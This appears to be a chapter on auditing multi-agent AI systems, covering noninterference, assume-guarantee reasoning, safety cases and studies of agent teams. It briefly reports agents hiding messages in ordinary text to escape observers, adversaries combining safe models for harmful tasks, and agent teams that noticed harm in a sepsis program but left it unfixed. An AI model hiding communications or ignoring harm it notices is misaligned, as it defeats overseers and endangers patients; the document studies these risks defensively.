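In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider call noninterference a hyperproperty. Unlike the payee claim, which concerns each run separately, noninterference concerns the whole set of runs, because one run is acceptable only if the system could also have produced certain others. McLean had earlier pointed out that Abadi and Lamport's composition rule doesn't cover properties like noninterference.

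This affects what auditors must recheck after an update. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so seeing one doesn't rule out either value of the secret. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the old version couldn't do, so it satisfies every single-run rule that the old version satisfied, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, if a developer restricts the invoice agent's choices, for instance about when to pay, the payee claim still holds, but the claim that payment times reveal nothing about the bank balance may no longer hold.

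Some hyperproperties are easier to refute. An auditor can run a deterministic system twice with the same public inputs and different secrets, and any difference in public outputs shows a leak. With a language model, the auditor has to hold the random choices constant or compare many runs.

Average response time over all runs is another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, and a failure rate is similar. If a developer claims that fewer than one evening note in a thousand misleads the manager, one misleading note doesn't disprove the claim. Most test results about models are rates like this, so the rules for combining "never" claims don't apply to them directly.

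### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

Suppose one agent can read the payroll and another can send email, but neither can do both. They can't leak a salary individually, but they can together if they can exchange messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which a forbidden result requires two abilities and each agent has one. Its conclusion that checking components individually can never give a formal guarantee about the whole is too strong, because the assume-guarantee rule can provide one if the auditor also proves that the payroll agent sends nothing secret to the emailing agent. The example does show that listing what each agent can do alone is not enough to establish that the whole system is safe.

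*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which adversaries combined individually safe models for harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone. A developer who tests only its own model can't rule this out, because it doesn't control the other model.

Reading the messages between agents may not be enough either. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) warns that agents could hide messages in ordinary text so well that even an observer who sees everything can't detect them. An auditor can limit this by restricting what agents can send and how often. If the payroll agent may send only "paid" or "not paid" once a month, it would take years to leak much.

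Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents proved safe alone can be unsafe together. Their main result is that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires knowing whether the harmless one finishes, which no general method can determine. But an auditor needs a proof about only one system, and can choose a system that makes the proof easy, such as one with a payment gate, which works without any prediction.

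### Teams built from one model

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured what happens when ordinary agents work together without an attacker. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had 400 patient records from which to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

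The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to favour. In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, building a news recommender that balanced misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing the model alone would not have predicted either result, nor would testing its teams on only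 the other task.

An AI annotator read the transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, though they explained the recommender results less well. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had a specification for one module, and none of the specifications covered the safety of the whole program.

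Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety document and making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The study covers only Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

The May 2026 position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* argues that how agents are connected matters more than how large or well trained they are. The safety lead improved the team without a change of model, which supports part of this claim. But the same team design lowered one model's score by 59 points and another's by about 1, so auditors have to consider the model and the connections together.

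### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users compete for something they share. They built 77 scenarios and usually ran each 20 times per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The scores for two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible result, were:

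| What the users share | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |

In the budget scenarios, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Communication didn't always help. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams scored 81 per cent without messaging and about 70 per cent with it.

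In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the final order was almost always sent the request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The researchers added a guard that blocks the order until the agent has read its waiting messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 cases, 73 per cent succeeded with the guard and 46 per cent without it. The guard is a rule about the order of two events, so an auditor could read it without understanding any of the agents.

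These scores don't show how often agent teams do serious harm, because they mostly measure usefulness and the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict. Teams also don't always do worse than the coordinator. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams' scores rose from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.

### Safety cases

An auditor needs a way to combine proofs, test results and interviews. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide a broad claim into narrower ones, explain why these are sufficient to support it, and give evidence for each. In a modular safety case, each claim also has an interface that lists what it relies on. This extends the assume-guarantee idea to every kind of evidence.

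The broad claim for the invoice agent might be that no payment goes to a fraudster's account:

| Claim | Evidence | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The gate pays only listed accounts | Machine-checked proof | A sound list; the proved software being in service |
| Every listed account has two employees' signatures | Reading the list keeper | Employees protecting their signing keys |
| Employees phone a supplier on a known number before signing | Interviews and trial requests | Employees keeping to the rule |
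| No other program can reach the bank | Inspecting credentials; attacking the surroundings | No exploitable flaw in the operating system |
| The software in service is the software the auditors checked | Attestation | The chip maker protecting its keys |

The auditor looks for a claim that supports each entry in the last column. Any entry without one is an assumption of the whole case, and the company should see it. Without the row about phone calls, for example, every remaining claim could be true and two deceived employees could still approve a fraudster's account.

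Even a short argument can leave out an assumption. *Trust by design* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) describes a refund department made up of six modules and uses a property of each to prove that every claim ends in approval or rejection. The module that chooses an employee to handle the claim requires an authorised employee to be free, but the final statement omits this condition. If the only authorised employee is the customer making the claim, the claim would wait forever, because employees may not handle their own refunds.

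### Ten claims at 99 per cent

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true and the auditors are 99 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, or about 90 per cent.

The auditors may not know whether the claims are independent, but they can still use the union bound, which holds either way. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, here 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the auditors can be at least 90 per cent confident that all ten are true.

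So independence makes little difference when every claim is necessary, and the number of claims matters much more. If auditors are 99 per cent confident in each of 100 claims, they can be only 37 per cent confident that all of them hold if the claims are independent, and the union bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90 per cent confidence in the whole without assuming independence, they would need 99.9 per cent confidence in each claim.

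How much protection a backup adds depends on whether it fails independently of the first safeguard. Two safeguards that each miss 1 per cent of attacks will both miss one attack in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but as many as one in 100 if they fail together. Safeguards built on the same model may well fail together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services. With two of the models tested, the groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so statistics on individual agents would not have shown the difference.

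Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply such calculations to agents. Their layers check the plan against instructions and policy, then whether the surroundings are suitable, then how the agent carries out the plan. If the layers succeed in events U, O and F, the chance that all three succeed is

Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O).

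If auditors know only the separate probabilities, they can use the union bound instead. Bensalem and colleagues list two open problems: estimating these probabilities from dependent data and extending the method to several agents.

These calculations omit any claim that nobody thought of. The auditors should therefore add an eleventh claim, that the other ten are sufficient. If they are only 80 per cent confident of that, the guaranteed figure falls from 90 to 70 per cent.

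### When one claim rests on testing and another on proof

Being 99 per cent confident in a proof is different from measuring a 99 per cent success rate. If auditors are 99 per cent confident in the proof about the gate, there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with its assumptions. If tests show that a model reads 99 per cent of invoices correctly, a company with 1,000 invoices a year should expect about ten mistakes.

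Suppose a proof shows that the gate allows no payment above what the company owes, provided the model has read the invoice correctly. Testers try 10,000 invoices and find no misreadings. The combined claim about payments is then no stronger than the test, which can't rule out misreadings on other invoices.

The developer can make the proof more useful by proving a limit that holds whatever the model does. If the gate limits payments to €10,000 a month for each of 40 suppliers, the company can't pay out more than €400,000 a month, however badly the model reads. Auditors can then use the tests to estimate how often mistakes will occur and the proof to determine the most those mistakes can cost.

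Connecting two tested components can also make their earlier test results unreliable. When one agent starts to receive another agent's messages instead of ordinary email, the failure rate measured before may no longer apply. The auditors have to test the agents together or restrict the messages to kinds the earlier tests covered.

### Designing agents that auditors can combine

The theory and the experiments both favour simple connections. Developers can make data flow one way where possible so that, for example, the agent reading email sends information to the agent planning payments and receives nothing back. They can give each shared resource, such as the running total of payments, a single owner that handles one request at a time. Messages with a few fixed fields are easier to reason about than free conversation. A person or an agent should also be responsible for each claim about the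 whole system.

The harness can check assumptions while the system runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which applies assumptions and guarantees to an agent's record of tool calls. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Separating the assumption from the guarantee helps auditors tell a faulty agent from a faulty policy service.

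Researchers could test whether such designs make groups of AI agents predictable. Auditors would examine each agent separately, write down its assumptions and guarantees, and publish a list of joint outcomes that these rule out. Another team would then connect the agents in the permitted ways and try to produce one of those outcomes. They could replace some agents with newer models or deliberately hostile ones, as long as the published guarantees still applied. They would also let the same agents communicate freely, to measure how much the restrictions reduce their usefulness.

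If 300 independent trials produced no forbidden outcome, the failure rate under those conditions would probably be below 1 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so 300 trials of similar size would take about 14 billion. The most informative failures would be those in which every agent kept its guarantee and every assumption held, because the mistake would then have to be in the auditors' reasoning about how the parts combine.
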